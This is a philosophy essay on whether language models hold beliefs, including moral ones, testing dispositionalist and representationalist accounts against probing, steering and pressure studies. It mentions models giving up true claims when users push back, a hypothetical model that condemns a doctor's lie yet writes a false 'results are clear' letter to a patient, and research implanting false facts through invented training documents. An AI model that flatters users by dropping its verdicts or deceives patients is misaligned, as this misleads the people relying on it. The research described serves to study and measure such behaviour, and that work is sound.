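In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini call a version of dispositionalism *narrow* if it counts only dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states, for example by drawing a conclusion. A *wide* version also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise at the empty fridge. Marcus and Stalnaker defended narrow versions, and Schwitzgebel defends a wide one.

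Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply both to the agents of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A program keeps each agent's observations, goals and plans in a text file and passes the relevant entries to a language model, which works out what the agent should do. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

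They conclude that agents like this have beliefs on every viable narrow version of dispositionalism. The best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its file, because having the sentence there gives the agent the right dispositions to speak, infer and act. On Schwitzgebel's wide version, an agent is clearly a believer only if it has conscious experiences. If it has none but its other dispositions are right, it is a borderline case.

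Suppose someone adds "It is wrong to lie to patients" to the hospital agent's file. On a narrow version of dispositionalism, this gives the agent a moral belief only if the sentence affects what it writes, infers and does in a wide range of situations. Schwitzgebel holds that a believer's history is irrelevant as long as the dispositions are present, so it would not matter that somebody typed the sentence in. He also has no reason to discount dispositions that developers trained into a model by rewarding answers that raters liked.

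But this makes beliefs rather easy to have. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, on Marcus's or Stalnaker's theory, even a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs if it responds to changes around it in ways that promote its goals. A program like that would have very few of the dispositions in Schwitzgebel's stereotypes, so he can say it hardly believes anything.

### Personality traits and excuses

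Schwitzgebel extends the comparison with extraversion, arguing that a creature with an extravert's dispositions, such as being talkative and fond of parties, would be just as extraverted even if its brain were completely different.

One good answer from a model tells us little about what it believes, just as one lively evening tells us little about whether someone is an extravert. An extravert can also spend an evening in silence because she has a sore throat. Dispositions hold only *other things being equal*, and an exception counts against a belief only if nothing excuses it. Joe may believe that there is beer in his fridge and still tell a thirsty guest that there isn't, because he is stingy. If speaking would set off a bomb, his silence doesn't count against the belief either. Each exception is limited to the situation that excuses it. If the guest leaves, or someone removes the bomb,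 Joe will again act as if there is beer in his fridge.

We have to limit which exceptions we excuse, or we could save any claim about anyone's beliefs. Schwitzgebel suggests a rough rule in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, which is that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless.

Under this rule, a language model's silence about the doctor is excused if a system prompt forbids medical topics. So is defending the lie in a speech that a novelist requested for a villain. But being agreeable does not excuse a model that withdraws its verdict whenever a user seems to want a different one. Users want something in nearly every conversation, so if their wishes were an excuse, the claim that the model believes the lie was wrong would predict almost nothing. The approval-seeking model of the previous section therefore lacks some of the dispositions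 that belief requires.

A harder case is a model whose developer has trained it to say that it has no moral opinions. If it disclaims any opinion about the doctor but tells every medical student who asks that they should not do what she did, its disclaimers look like Joe's denials, an exception to a pattern that otherwise holds. If its advice is also noncommittal, the model does not show that pattern.

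### The five conditions for belief\*

Belief\* leaves conscious experience out of account. Schwitzgebel suggests that a language model believes\* a claim if it meets roughly these five conditions:

1. **Direct answers.** It consistently affirms the claim, in some wording, when someone asks.
2. **Use when relevant.** It often brings the claim in when the claim bears on something else it is writing.
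3. **Rare denial.** It seldom denies the claim, professes ignorance about it, or denies something that plainly follows from it.
4. **Inference.** When the claim and its other beliefs\* plainly imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it usually draws that conclusion.
5. **Stability.** All this stays fairly constant unless someone presents new evidence against the claim.

The table gives one test of each condition for the claim that the doctor's lie was wrong.

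| Condition | Test prompt | Passing result | Failing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | "Was the doctor wrong to say the scan looked fine?", in several wordings | Says each time that she was | Condemns the lie in one wording and approves it in another |
| Use when relevant | "Write some advice for new doctors on giving bad news." | Warns them not to mislead patients to make it easier on themselves | Suggests saying whatever ends the appointment soonest |
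| Rare denial | "Isn't this all just opinion? Can anyone say the lie was wrong?" | Grants that people disagree about ethics, but still says that the lie was wrong | Says that nobody can know and that it has no view |
| Inference | "This hospital apologises to every patient whom its staff have wronged. Does it owe her an apology?" | Says that it does, because the doctor wronged her | Repeats that the lie was wrong, then says that there is nothing to apologise for |
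| Stability | "No, you're mistaken. Think again.", several times, with no reason given | Keeps to its verdict and asks for a reason | Apologises and says that the lie was acceptable |

The conditions contain no numbers, and Schwitzgebel considers their vagueness an advantage because ordinary talk of beliefs and traits is just as vague. He recommends asking only whether a model meets the conditions well enough for the purpose at hand.

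The stability condition is harder to apply to a moral claim than to a factual one. Evidence that Paris is no longer the capital of France would be something like a news report, whereas evidence against a moral claim is more often an argument or a consequence that nobody had considered. A model that reconsidered its verdict after hearing a good argument would not fail the condition, so whoever scores the test must judge which arguments are good. The prompt in the table avoids this problem by giving no argument.

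The list also has a gap when one applies it to morality. A model could pass all five tests and then, working as the hospital's assistant, write to the patient that her results are clear. The letter says something false about her scan, but it doesn't deny that lying to her is wrong. For the claim that Paris is the capital of France, what a model writes about Paris is nearly all there is to test. Believing that something is wrong normally also involves some reluctance to do it. Schwitzgebel says that one could add further conditions, and a sixth about conduct would be an obvious choice for moral claims. (Whether moral belief strictly requires such reluctance is a question for the section on moral belief.)

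### How close the models come

Schwitzgebel concluded in March 2025 that language models did not generally meet the conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs, and sometimes declined to choose. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and gave iron the atomic number 27. It then listed the elements in order, with cobalt at 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought it was wrong to say that the models had beliefs\* on these subjects. The models were very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and used its implications well, which he thought was probably enough for belief\*.

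Later evidence on common knowledge is less reassuring. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026 on five claims that hardly anyone doubts. They opened each conversation with a falsehood, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, which the model rejected. They then pressed the model without offering evidence about the claim itself, for example by telling it that friends trust each other, asking how it could know anything it had only read, or using its earlier concessions against it. They counted the model as giving in if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment.

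In the October conversations, Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted that Barcelona is the capital after the user appealed to their friendship. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek Chat gave up the claim that two plus two is four. Some of the February models held out longer and resisted tactics that had worked on their predecessors, but their resistance was also incomplete.

On Schwitzgebel's conditions, giving in to such pressure is a failure of stability, because the user has presented no evidence. However, Sokol and colleagues were looking for any way to make a model abandon each claim, and their examples don't show how often a model would give in during an ordinary conversation. A disposition can be robust in normal circumstances and still fail under a determined attack. Someone who insists for an hour that two plus two is five can get a friend to say she agrees, but probably can't make her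 doubt that the answer is four.

The evidence on use and inference is more favorable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that the degrees of belief it inferred for the most capable models predicted their decisions, even in formats and subject areas left out of the data used to fit its statistical model. These models were also less prone to inconsistencies such as calling an event 60% likely and then turning down a bet on it at two to one. So the most capable models of 2026 act on the claims they make, even in situations that look quite different from being asked about them.

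Neither study tested a moral claim, so we have to judge how models would treat the doctor's lie by comparing it with the examples that were tested. It is much closer to the Paris example than to the waffles one. Most people who discuss such a lie condemn it, and a model will have been trained on many of those discussions, so we would expect it to answer direct questions well and to use the claim often when it is relevant. Stability is more doubtful. Sceptical questions about how anyone could know a thing swayed some models even on arithmetic, and these questions have more force in ethics, where philosophers take them seriously. Sokol and colleagues also cite Moore and colleagues, who found models reasonably consistent on simple factual topics but less so on controversial ones. That matters most for details people disagree about, such as how much a waiver covers.

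On the evidence so far, it is reasonable to say that a strong 2026 model believes\* the lie was wrong, if the purpose is to predict what it will tell an ordinary user. It would be rash to call its verdicts on disputed cases beliefs\* before checking how often they change with the prompt.

### In-between belief

Some people match half of the stereotype for a belief and badly fail to match the rest. Schwitzgebel's best-known example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues, sincerely and well, that all races are equally intelligent. Yet when she looks around a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark than when other students do, and her bias affects her grading. She may know this about herself and try to correct it.

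Schwitzgebel says it isn't quite right to say either that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent or that she doesn't. Hers is an *in-between* case, like that of a woman who is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. Once we have described exactly when such a woman tells the truth and when she doesn't, there is no further fact about whether she is "really" honest. A simple answer may still do in conversation. It is right to tell a debate organiser who wants to know which side Juliet will take that she believes the races are equally intelligent, and it is fair for one black student to tell another who is considering her class that she doesn't.

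In-between belief is different from being unsure. Juliet is wholly confident that the races are equal when she argues the point, but at other times she reacts like someone who has never accepted it. If she were unsure, she might be 60% confident, as she might be about an election.

Other philosophers want a definite answer. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that belief is what governs our considered, rational responses, so on their view Juliet believes in equality. Gendler calls her contrary habits *aliefs*. David Hunter judges belief by how people act, and would say that Juliet believes the races are unequal. Darrell Rowbottom would say that her belief changes with the situation, and Brie Gertler that she believes both at once.

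A model that always condemns the doctor's lie in conversation but writes the letter when told to would be a case of this kind. On Gendler's view, one might say that it believes the lie is wrong and writes the letter out of something like habit. That explanation fits Juliet better than it fits a model, because her biased reactions are quick and unreflective, whereas a model may reason at length about how to word the letter before sending it. It isn't clear whether the condemnation or the letter would be its considered response.

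Schwitzgebel's approach does not require us to choose between saying that the model has the belief and saying that it lacks it. A student who wants help with an essay on medical ethics could reasonably say that the model believes such lies are wrong, but a hospital should not rely on that description when deciding whether to let the model write to patients.

Schwitzgebel (2012) also has a moral reason for looking beyond what people say. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, he complains that if beliefs were whatever we sincerely endorse, we could take comfort in our fine principles while living quite differently. He suspects that agreeing with high-sounding clichés, such as the claim that a human life is worth more than any sum of money, often involves little more than a feeling of agreement, and he calls such a judgment a *wraith*. Language models are very good at producing high-sounding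 sentences, so the warning applies to them at least as much as to us.

### If belief requires consciousness

Suppose a model passes every test in the table and also refuses to write the letter. On a narrow version of dispositionalism, it believes that the lie was wrong. On Schwitzgebel's wide version, if it has no experiences, it is at best an in-between believer.

Schwitzgebel supports the wide version by arguing that we care about more than behaviour when we ask what people believe. If you wonder what a friend thinks of your new partner's plaid dungarees, you want to know what she is quietly thinking as well as what she will say. He then imagines someone who behaves exactly as if she found the dungarees hideous, but who feels secret delight whenever she sees them, or experiences only the sound of a trumpet. Most of us would hesitate to say that she believes they are hideous. He grants that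 intuitions probably differ if the person has no experience at all, which is the case that matters for language models.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that belief needs experience. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious. They add that, to their knowledge, Schwitzgebel has not shown that his wide theory explains anything a narrow one can't.

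One could also argue from Schwitzgebel's own treatment of excuses that an inability to feel shouldn't count against a language model. He allows that a paralysed creature can have beliefs about the weather, because its incapacity excuses its failure to act on them. Similarly, we say that a dog believes there is a bone by the tree even though it can't talk. Perhaps he could answer that the paralysed creature and the dog each have a good part of an inner life, and that this is much of what we were asking about. But he also admits that we often care a good deal more about behaviour than about inner life, which weakens that answer.

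The disagreement may not last in practice. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will find it convenient to say what a nursing robot "thinks" about where the pills are, that they will forget the asterisk, and that the word "belief" will gradually change meaning. This change in usage would not show that the robot had experiences, and people who care about experiences would need another word.

In-between belief therefore covers two different kinds of model. One behaves exactly as a believer would but feels nothing, and the other condemns the lie but writes the letter anyway. A hospital has reason to worry about the second kind but, for its own purposes, little reason to worry about the first.

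### Describing and explaining

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) object that the theory describes what believers do without explaining it. If we ask why the model condemned the half-truth as well as the lie, replying "because it is disposed to condemn both" seems to restate the question rather than answer it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's central argument concerns causes. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and a disposition to condemn lies does nothing until something triggers it. In a mind, they argue, the trigger would be something like the activation of a mental representation. Inference raises the same problem. Believing that the half-truth deceives the patient, and that such deception is wrong, causes a person to believe that the half-truth is wrong. If one belief can cause another, it seems to be an inner state that interacts with other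 inner states. A dispositionalist could say that the cause is whatever underlies the dispositions, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that we then need to know what that is. They see no hope of matching particular beliefs to particular brain areas, which leaves mental representations, and a dispositionalist who accepts those as the causes has conceded most of the argument.

They support this with an old experiment on sorting cards. People asked to make a pile of spades and clubs were much faster, and made fewer mistakes, than people asked to make a pile of cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though both instructions pick out the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference: the second group had to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" each time. They argue that a dispositionalist can say that one group was disposed to sort quickly and the other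 slowly, but can't explain why.

They similarly hold that Juliet has egalitarian and racist beliefs stored in separate parts of her memory. On their account, she draws on the egalitarian beliefs when she plans or argues, while the racist ones drive her quick reactions. This gives a definite answer to what she believes and suggests where to look for the cause of her behaviour.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that personality traits can help us predict and understand people. If we know that someone is conscientious, we can expect her not to leave dirty dishes in the sink. But they deny that her conscientiousness is a part of her that causes her to wash them. If beliefs are like traits, then beliefs don't cause behaviour in that way either, which they find hard to accept.

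Schwitzgebel replies that we do explain events by dispositions, as when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. If fragility can cause a glass to break, a belief can cause someone to speak. If fragility can't, we have to explain away our talk of causes in both cases. He is also willing to consider identifying a belief with whatever underlies its dispositions, if getting the causes right requires it.

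His other reply is that discoveries about how people sort cards are about human minds. They can't show what belief is in general, since aliens or machines might have beliefs and be built quite differently. This reply is more persuasive here, because language models are machines built quite differently from us.

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that representationalists commit themselves to a cartoon sketch of the mind. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), an extract from that work, he names Jerry Fodor and Mandelbaum as inspirations for the "industrial-strength" view he is attacking. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and fewer than 127, which raises the question of which of these beliefs she has stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum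 answer that this is an empirical question, since other things being equal people should take longer to work out an answer than to retrieve one.

The demand for an explanation does have some force for language models. If a model condemns such lies on a thousand prompts, knowing what produces the pattern would help us predict whether it will condemn them on the next one. A dispositionalist can accept this. She can study a model's inner workings to find out what its dispositions are, and still say that its belief consists in those dispositions.

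The two theories can disagree when someone has the inner state without the dispositions, or the reverse. Schwitzgebel imagines a woman called Andi who has a sentence meaning "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored in her head, in the right place for a belief. Yet she would guess that they are born no more than three feet tall, and would be astonished if a zookeeper corrected her. He thinks most people would deny that she believes the stored sentence. Many representationalists could agree, because a sentence that never affects what Andi says or expects doesn't play the causal role of a belief. They would disagree with him about a model that gave all the right answers about the doctor without a matching inner state.

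## Representationalism: belief as an internal state with the right role

Even if a model always condemned the doctor's lie, a representationalist would still want to know whether its condemnations came from an internal state that represents the lie as wrong.

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of the theory. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), he held that beliefs have contents that can be true or false, and that they cause behaviour and other thoughts roughly as common sense expects. He explained this by supposing that people have sentence-like representations in their heads. Whether one of these is a belief depends on how the person uses it. A nurse who believes that a lie was wrong and a nurse who only wonders whether it was have representations with the same meaning, but only the first relies on hers when she reasons and acts. So a belief needs both a content and a role, and a system could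 have the content without the role.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argued that an internal state becomes a belief when learning gives it control over behaviour because of the information it carries. Carrying information is not enough, since tree rings carry information about a tree's age but the tree has no beliefs. Suppose a jay eats a monarch butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids anything with orange and black wings. The brain state that responds to such wings now makes the jay keep away because that state indicated monarchs. Indicating monarchs has become the state's function, so the jay makes a mistake when a harmless lookalike triggers it.

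A state's history therefore matters on Dretske's account, but not on Schwitzgebel's. Training might well give some state of a language model control over the model's answers because that state correlated with wrong acts. But those acts would nearly always have been ones that people condemn, so it is unclear whether the state's function would be to indicate that an act is wrong or that people condemn it.

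### Reading and altering a network's states

At each of its layers, a network has a long list of activations for each token. A *linear probe* is a small separate program that tries to extract one piece of information from them. To build a probe for truth, researchers run many true and false sentences through the model, record the activations *h* at the end of each sentence, and look for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

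p = σ(w · h + b)

comes out near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along it a sentence lies. The probe never receives the sentence itself.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares the probe to a woman who forecasts share prices well by reversing the predictions of her uncle, who is always wrong. Her forecasts depend entirely on what he says, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions.

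To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene. They can remove a state, copy it in from a run on a different prompt, or push the activations along a direction *v*:

h ← h + αv

where α sets how hard they push. Then they see whether the output changes as it should. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that state.

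### Four criteria for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that an internal state should meet to be treated as a belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | In the diagnosis example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What a probe decodes from the state is mostly true, on questions where the model should know the answer | The state marks "the lie was wrong" as true |
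| Coherence | The state respects logic and survives rewording | "The doctor did wrong by lying" gets the same mark, and "the lie was not wrong" gets the opposite one |
| Uniformity | The same state, decoded in the same way, works across subjects | A direction found with sentences about cities also sorts sentences about lying to patients |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Reversing the mark makes the model defend the lie and see nothing wrong with the half-truth |

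Coherence also applies to compound sentences, so the same probe should work on "the lie was wrong and the patient was competent". The uniformity requirement is partly for convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth with a different method for each subject, and would then have beliefs of a sort but no single belief-like representation. Use is hard to test because output depends on goals as well as beliefs. A model that aims to deceive people also does better with true beliefs, but it uses them differently from an honest model.

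Accuracy is especially hard to measure in ethics because researchers need sentences whose truth is settled. For this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "humans have free will", and their earlier list of sentences too disputed to label includes "We are morally responsible for our choices." The doctor's lie is probably safe to label, since few people would defend it, but how much a patient's waiver covers is not. A test of moral accuracy therefore has to leave out the cases in which we would most like to know what the model thinks.

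For models in general, Herrmann and Levinstein require true beliefs rather than reasonable ones, because reasonableness is harder to test and because they want true beliefs to help explain why models succeed. That explanation works well for geography but less well for morality, because a model can predict what people will write about a doctor's lie by representing what people think of such lies, whether or not those people are right.

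### Wrong, or widely condemned?

Suppose researchers train a probe on a thousand acts that nearly everyone agrees about, half wrong and half innocent, and it sorts new examples almost perfectly. The probe may have found a state representing wrongness, but a state representing "most people disapprove" would have done equally well, because the two coincide on every training example. Levinstein and Herrmann raise the same problem for probes of factual truth, which might pick out "true and commonly believed" or "believed by most Westerners". The problem is worse for moral probes, because their labels usually come from what human raters agree on.

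To separate the two, researchers need cases in which the people in the story misjudge the doctor's conduct, but nobody would dispute the labels. They can create such cases by making those people mistaken about the facts.

| Case | A state for "wrong" | A state for "people disapprove" |
|---|---|---|
| She lies for her own comfort, and everyone finds out and condemns her | High | High |
| She lies for her own comfort, but everyone thinks she told the truth and praises her | High | Low |
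| She tells the truth, but everyone thinks she lied and condemns her | Low | High |
| She tells the truth, and everyone knows it and praises her | Low | Low |

Researchers would train the probe on ordinary cases and test it on the middle two. They should also vary the wording, in case the probe responds to words like "condemns".

A probe that passes could still be tracking what people would think if they knew the facts. Adding a story in which a fully informed society approves of such lies would rule out that the probe is tracking the opinion of people in the story, but the model might still be tracking the opinion of people in its training data. To test for this, researchers could ask the model both whether the lie was wrong and what share of people would call it wrong, then find the internal states behind each answer and intervene on them. If the model represents wrongness separately, changing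 one state should reverse the verdict without affecting the estimate of public opinion, and changing another should alter the estimate without affecting the verdict. If a single state drives both answers, the simpler conclusion is that it represents disapproval. The test can't refute someone who thinks wrongness is simply disapproval by one's society, since she would expect no separation.

### A consistency test that ignores truth

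In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses pairs consisting of a sentence and its negation. Let *p⁺* be the probe's output for "the doctor's lie was wrong" and *p⁻* its output for "the doctor's lie was not wrong". Training adjusts the probe to reduce the average, over many pairs, of

L = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which penalises outputs that don't add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss is zero only when one output is 1 and the other is 0.

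Now take any property that exactly one sentence in each pair has, and let the probe output 1 for the sentence that has it and 0 for the other. The outputs add up to 1 and the smaller is 0, so

L = (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0

"Most people would agree with this sentence" is such a property whenever most people agree with one side and not the other. "The cynical old surgeon would agree with this" is another, and it gives the opposite answer about the doctor. Even "this sentence doesn't contain the word *not*" gets a perfect score. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probabilities of any claim and its negation add up to 1, and the claim can be "this is true and commonly believed" as easily as "this is true". Checking more of the laws of probability would eliminate some of these properties, but would not come close to isolating truth.

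This also happened in practice when Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using pairs of sentences about science and companies. The losses were tiny, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50 to 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score on this measure. At the last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.968 to sentences without a negation and 0.035 to those with one, although about half of each group were true. It had learned to detect negation, even though the researchers had adjusted the activations to hide which sentences were negated.

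### How later probes did better

Labelled data had not solved the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a 2023 method by Azaria and Mitchell, training probes on labelled sentences about animals, cities and other subjects. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83% of sentences about scientific facts, a subject they had not been trained on. When the sentences were negated, so that "the earth orbits the sun" became "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%. Adding the original scientific sentences and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific sentences to only 53 to 60%.

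Later work partly explains this. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one whose relation to truth depends on whether the sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on sentences without negation can easily confuse the two. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions in capable models but not in weaker ones, and probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically transformed ones. It also cautions that such probes probably capture a mixture of truth and widely accepted belief. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several kinds of probe across 48 combinations of models and datasets. Only one kind found directions that were robust, transferred to new data, and affected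 the output.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They found strong accuracy in large models. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports the use criterion. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that held across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads, the components that bring information forward from earlier tokens. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts.

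This is good evidence that large models have belief-like states about ordinary matters, and it suggests a test for moral ones. Researchers could find a truth direction using only factual sentences and then apply it to "the doctor's lie was wrong". If the model represents that sentence as true in the same way as "Paris is in France", it represents the moral claim as something that can be true or false. But if the direction partly tracks common opinion, the result would again be ambiguous.

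### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied belief by trying to make Meta's Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time. The claims ranged from the plausible (a golfer refused to join a rival tour) to the absurd (gravity follows an inverse cube law). They compared three methods: a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit to the weights that changes one short statement at a time, and further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true.

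They then tested how widely the model applied the false claim, how firmly it kept to the claim under pressure, and whether its activations for the claim resembled those for genuine facts. One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how widely the model applied it, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To apply pressure, they told the model that its training had included a falsehood, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

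The direct edits did badly throughout. Prompting the model and training it on the documents both led it to use the false claims in its work. Under pressure, the prompted model often abandoned the claims, while the trained model usually maintained them and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Training on the documents worked less well for absurd claims. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it.

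Probing the model's internal states gave less clear results. Ordinary truth probes classed most of the implanted claims as true after both prompting and document training. So a probe can class a claim as true that the model will abandon after a few turns of argument. In a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible of those implanted by documents. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probes may have responded to oddities of the invented documents, such as their frequent use of words expressing surprise.

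A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained a model on documents that took the facts in its prompt for granted. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the beliefs still gave way when someone pushed back over several turns, and did so more than beliefs trained into the weights.

None of this involved moral claims, and Slocum and colleagues say they did not study normative beliefs. But their method would work well for the doctor case. If a model holds its verdict as deeply as an ordinary fact, it should use that verdict when advising new doctors and still hold it after a hostile debate.

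### Looking for moral states

Researchers have recently looked for morality inside models, but many of their experiments find moral subject matter, which is less than a moral belief. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on small open models, each to separate neutral sentences from sentences about one moral concern, such as care, fairness or loyalty. The six directions the probes found were distinct but related. Their average similarity was 0.26, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore distinguish kinds of moral concern. However, a probe for care might respond in the same way to "the lie was cruel" and "the lie was kind", because both are about care. Reblitz-Richardson similarly concludes that the model's states for moral dilemmas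 represent a conflict rather than a settled judgment.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, went further by intervening. In 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found directions for five moral concerns, using breaches of social convention as a control. Pushing activations along these directions shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways, so these states do affect output. But a state can do that by making the model attend to loyalty, for example, without being a belief about what loyalty requires.

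An internal representation of a moral verdict is closer to what a representationalist needs. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, looked for one direction that tracks whether a question appeals to a rule or to consequences, and another that tracks whether the act is acceptable. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the two directions were almost independent, with a correlation below 0.04. Pushing along the acceptability direction in Qwen2.5-7B shifted answers to some questions by about one standard deviation. The labels came from existing collections of human judgments, so this direction could still be tracking what most people accept.

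Shi also shows that a perfect score can be misleading. The probe for rules and consequences was right 100% of the time on questions that followed the templates in its training data. On 32 new questions with different wording, it was right 59.4% of the time, while a simple keyword search was right 75% of the time.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) designed an experiment to separate morality from what usually accompanies it. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one respect. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one, and some differ in manners, such as greeting a host and avoiding one. Other pairs differ in prudence, taste or the quality of evidence, or describe a good or bad thing without judging anyone. Five people rated the pairs without knowing their categories, and 227 pairs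 remained. The researchers tested 14 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and asked each to complete either "… is morally" or "… is".

In each model, they had already picked the ten attention heads whose effect on the answer differed most between moral and neutral prompts. On the new pairs, these heads were not specifically moral. When the prompt included the word "morally", the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, their share was slightly smaller on moral pairs (0.90). But on 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, removing these heads still reduced the difference between the models' answers to acceptable and unacceptable cases by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads.

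The models could also identify which kind of standard a phrase involved, matching the human raters 81 to 92% of the time when asked. This information had a small effect on their verdicts. In seven of the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, removing or swapping the direction for moral words weakened moral preferences by 2 to 11%, and other preferences by less or not at all.

So in these fairly small models, the state that most influences the moral verdicts seems to mean something like "bad", with a little information about the kind of badness. That needn't count against moral belief, since some psychologists think that people also judge both morals and manners with one general capacity. But finding a state that drives a moral verdict isn't enough to show that the state means "morally wrong".

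Liga and colleagues also found a simpler error. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, some internal features that had looked moral were mainly detecting the word "morally". They had looked moral because they were active on moral prompts, which ended with that word. When the researchers replaced it with "typically", the features' average activation fell from 0.150 to 0.007. Adding "morally" to the end of neutral prompts raised the average from 0.001 to 0.096.

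### Does looking inside make the question easier?

Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists can infer a model's beliefs and desires from what we observe more easily than interpretationists can. Their reason, which Friedman and Duede quote, is that we have little behavioural evidence about models but "perfect internal access". Researchers can record the activity of every unit in a network and rerun it on the same input with one internal state changed, which nobody can do with a human brain.

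Friedman and Duede reply that internal findings can't identify a belief unless researchers also study behaviour in many different settings. Their main example is *acceptance*, which means treating a claim as a premise whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent. This acceptance guides what she says, is consistent with the rest of her case and covers many subjects, so it could meet all the criteria for a belief. But acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts. Researchers would therefore have to change the stakes and the evidence and see what the model does, because a probe trained on a single set of labelled sentences won't distinguish the two.

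Friedman and Duede also worry that probes find whatever concepts researchers look for. Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello got very different results depending on whether they looked for "black" and "white" or for "mine" and "yours". Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, Friedman and Duede say that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation.

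The experiment on implanted facts supports them. Truth probes gave similar results for prompted and trained models, and only a debate showed that one gave up the claim much more readily than the other. Goldstein and Levinstein's point about scarce behaviour is also somewhat weaker now that models work as agents and leave long records of their actions.

But behaviour can't separate the belief and approval explanations if raters rewarded true answers in every case. A representationalist could still look for separate states for "wrong" and "will please the raters", and intervene to see which one the verdict depended on. Researchers need behaviour to establish what a state does, and internal evidence to choose between states that produce the same behaviour. (Whether unstable outputs would show that there is no such state is a question for a later section.)

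### Is there a fact about what is stored?

Schwitzgebel doubts that there is always something so definite to find. Suppose a model gives all the right answers about the doctor's lie. It might have stored "lying to patients for one's own comfort is wrong", "deceiving people who trust you is wrong", or "doctors owe patients the truth unless they waive it", since all three fit its answers. Schwitzgebel objects that there may be no fact about exactly which of these a person or a machine has stored, and that a theory of belief shouldn't depend on there being one.

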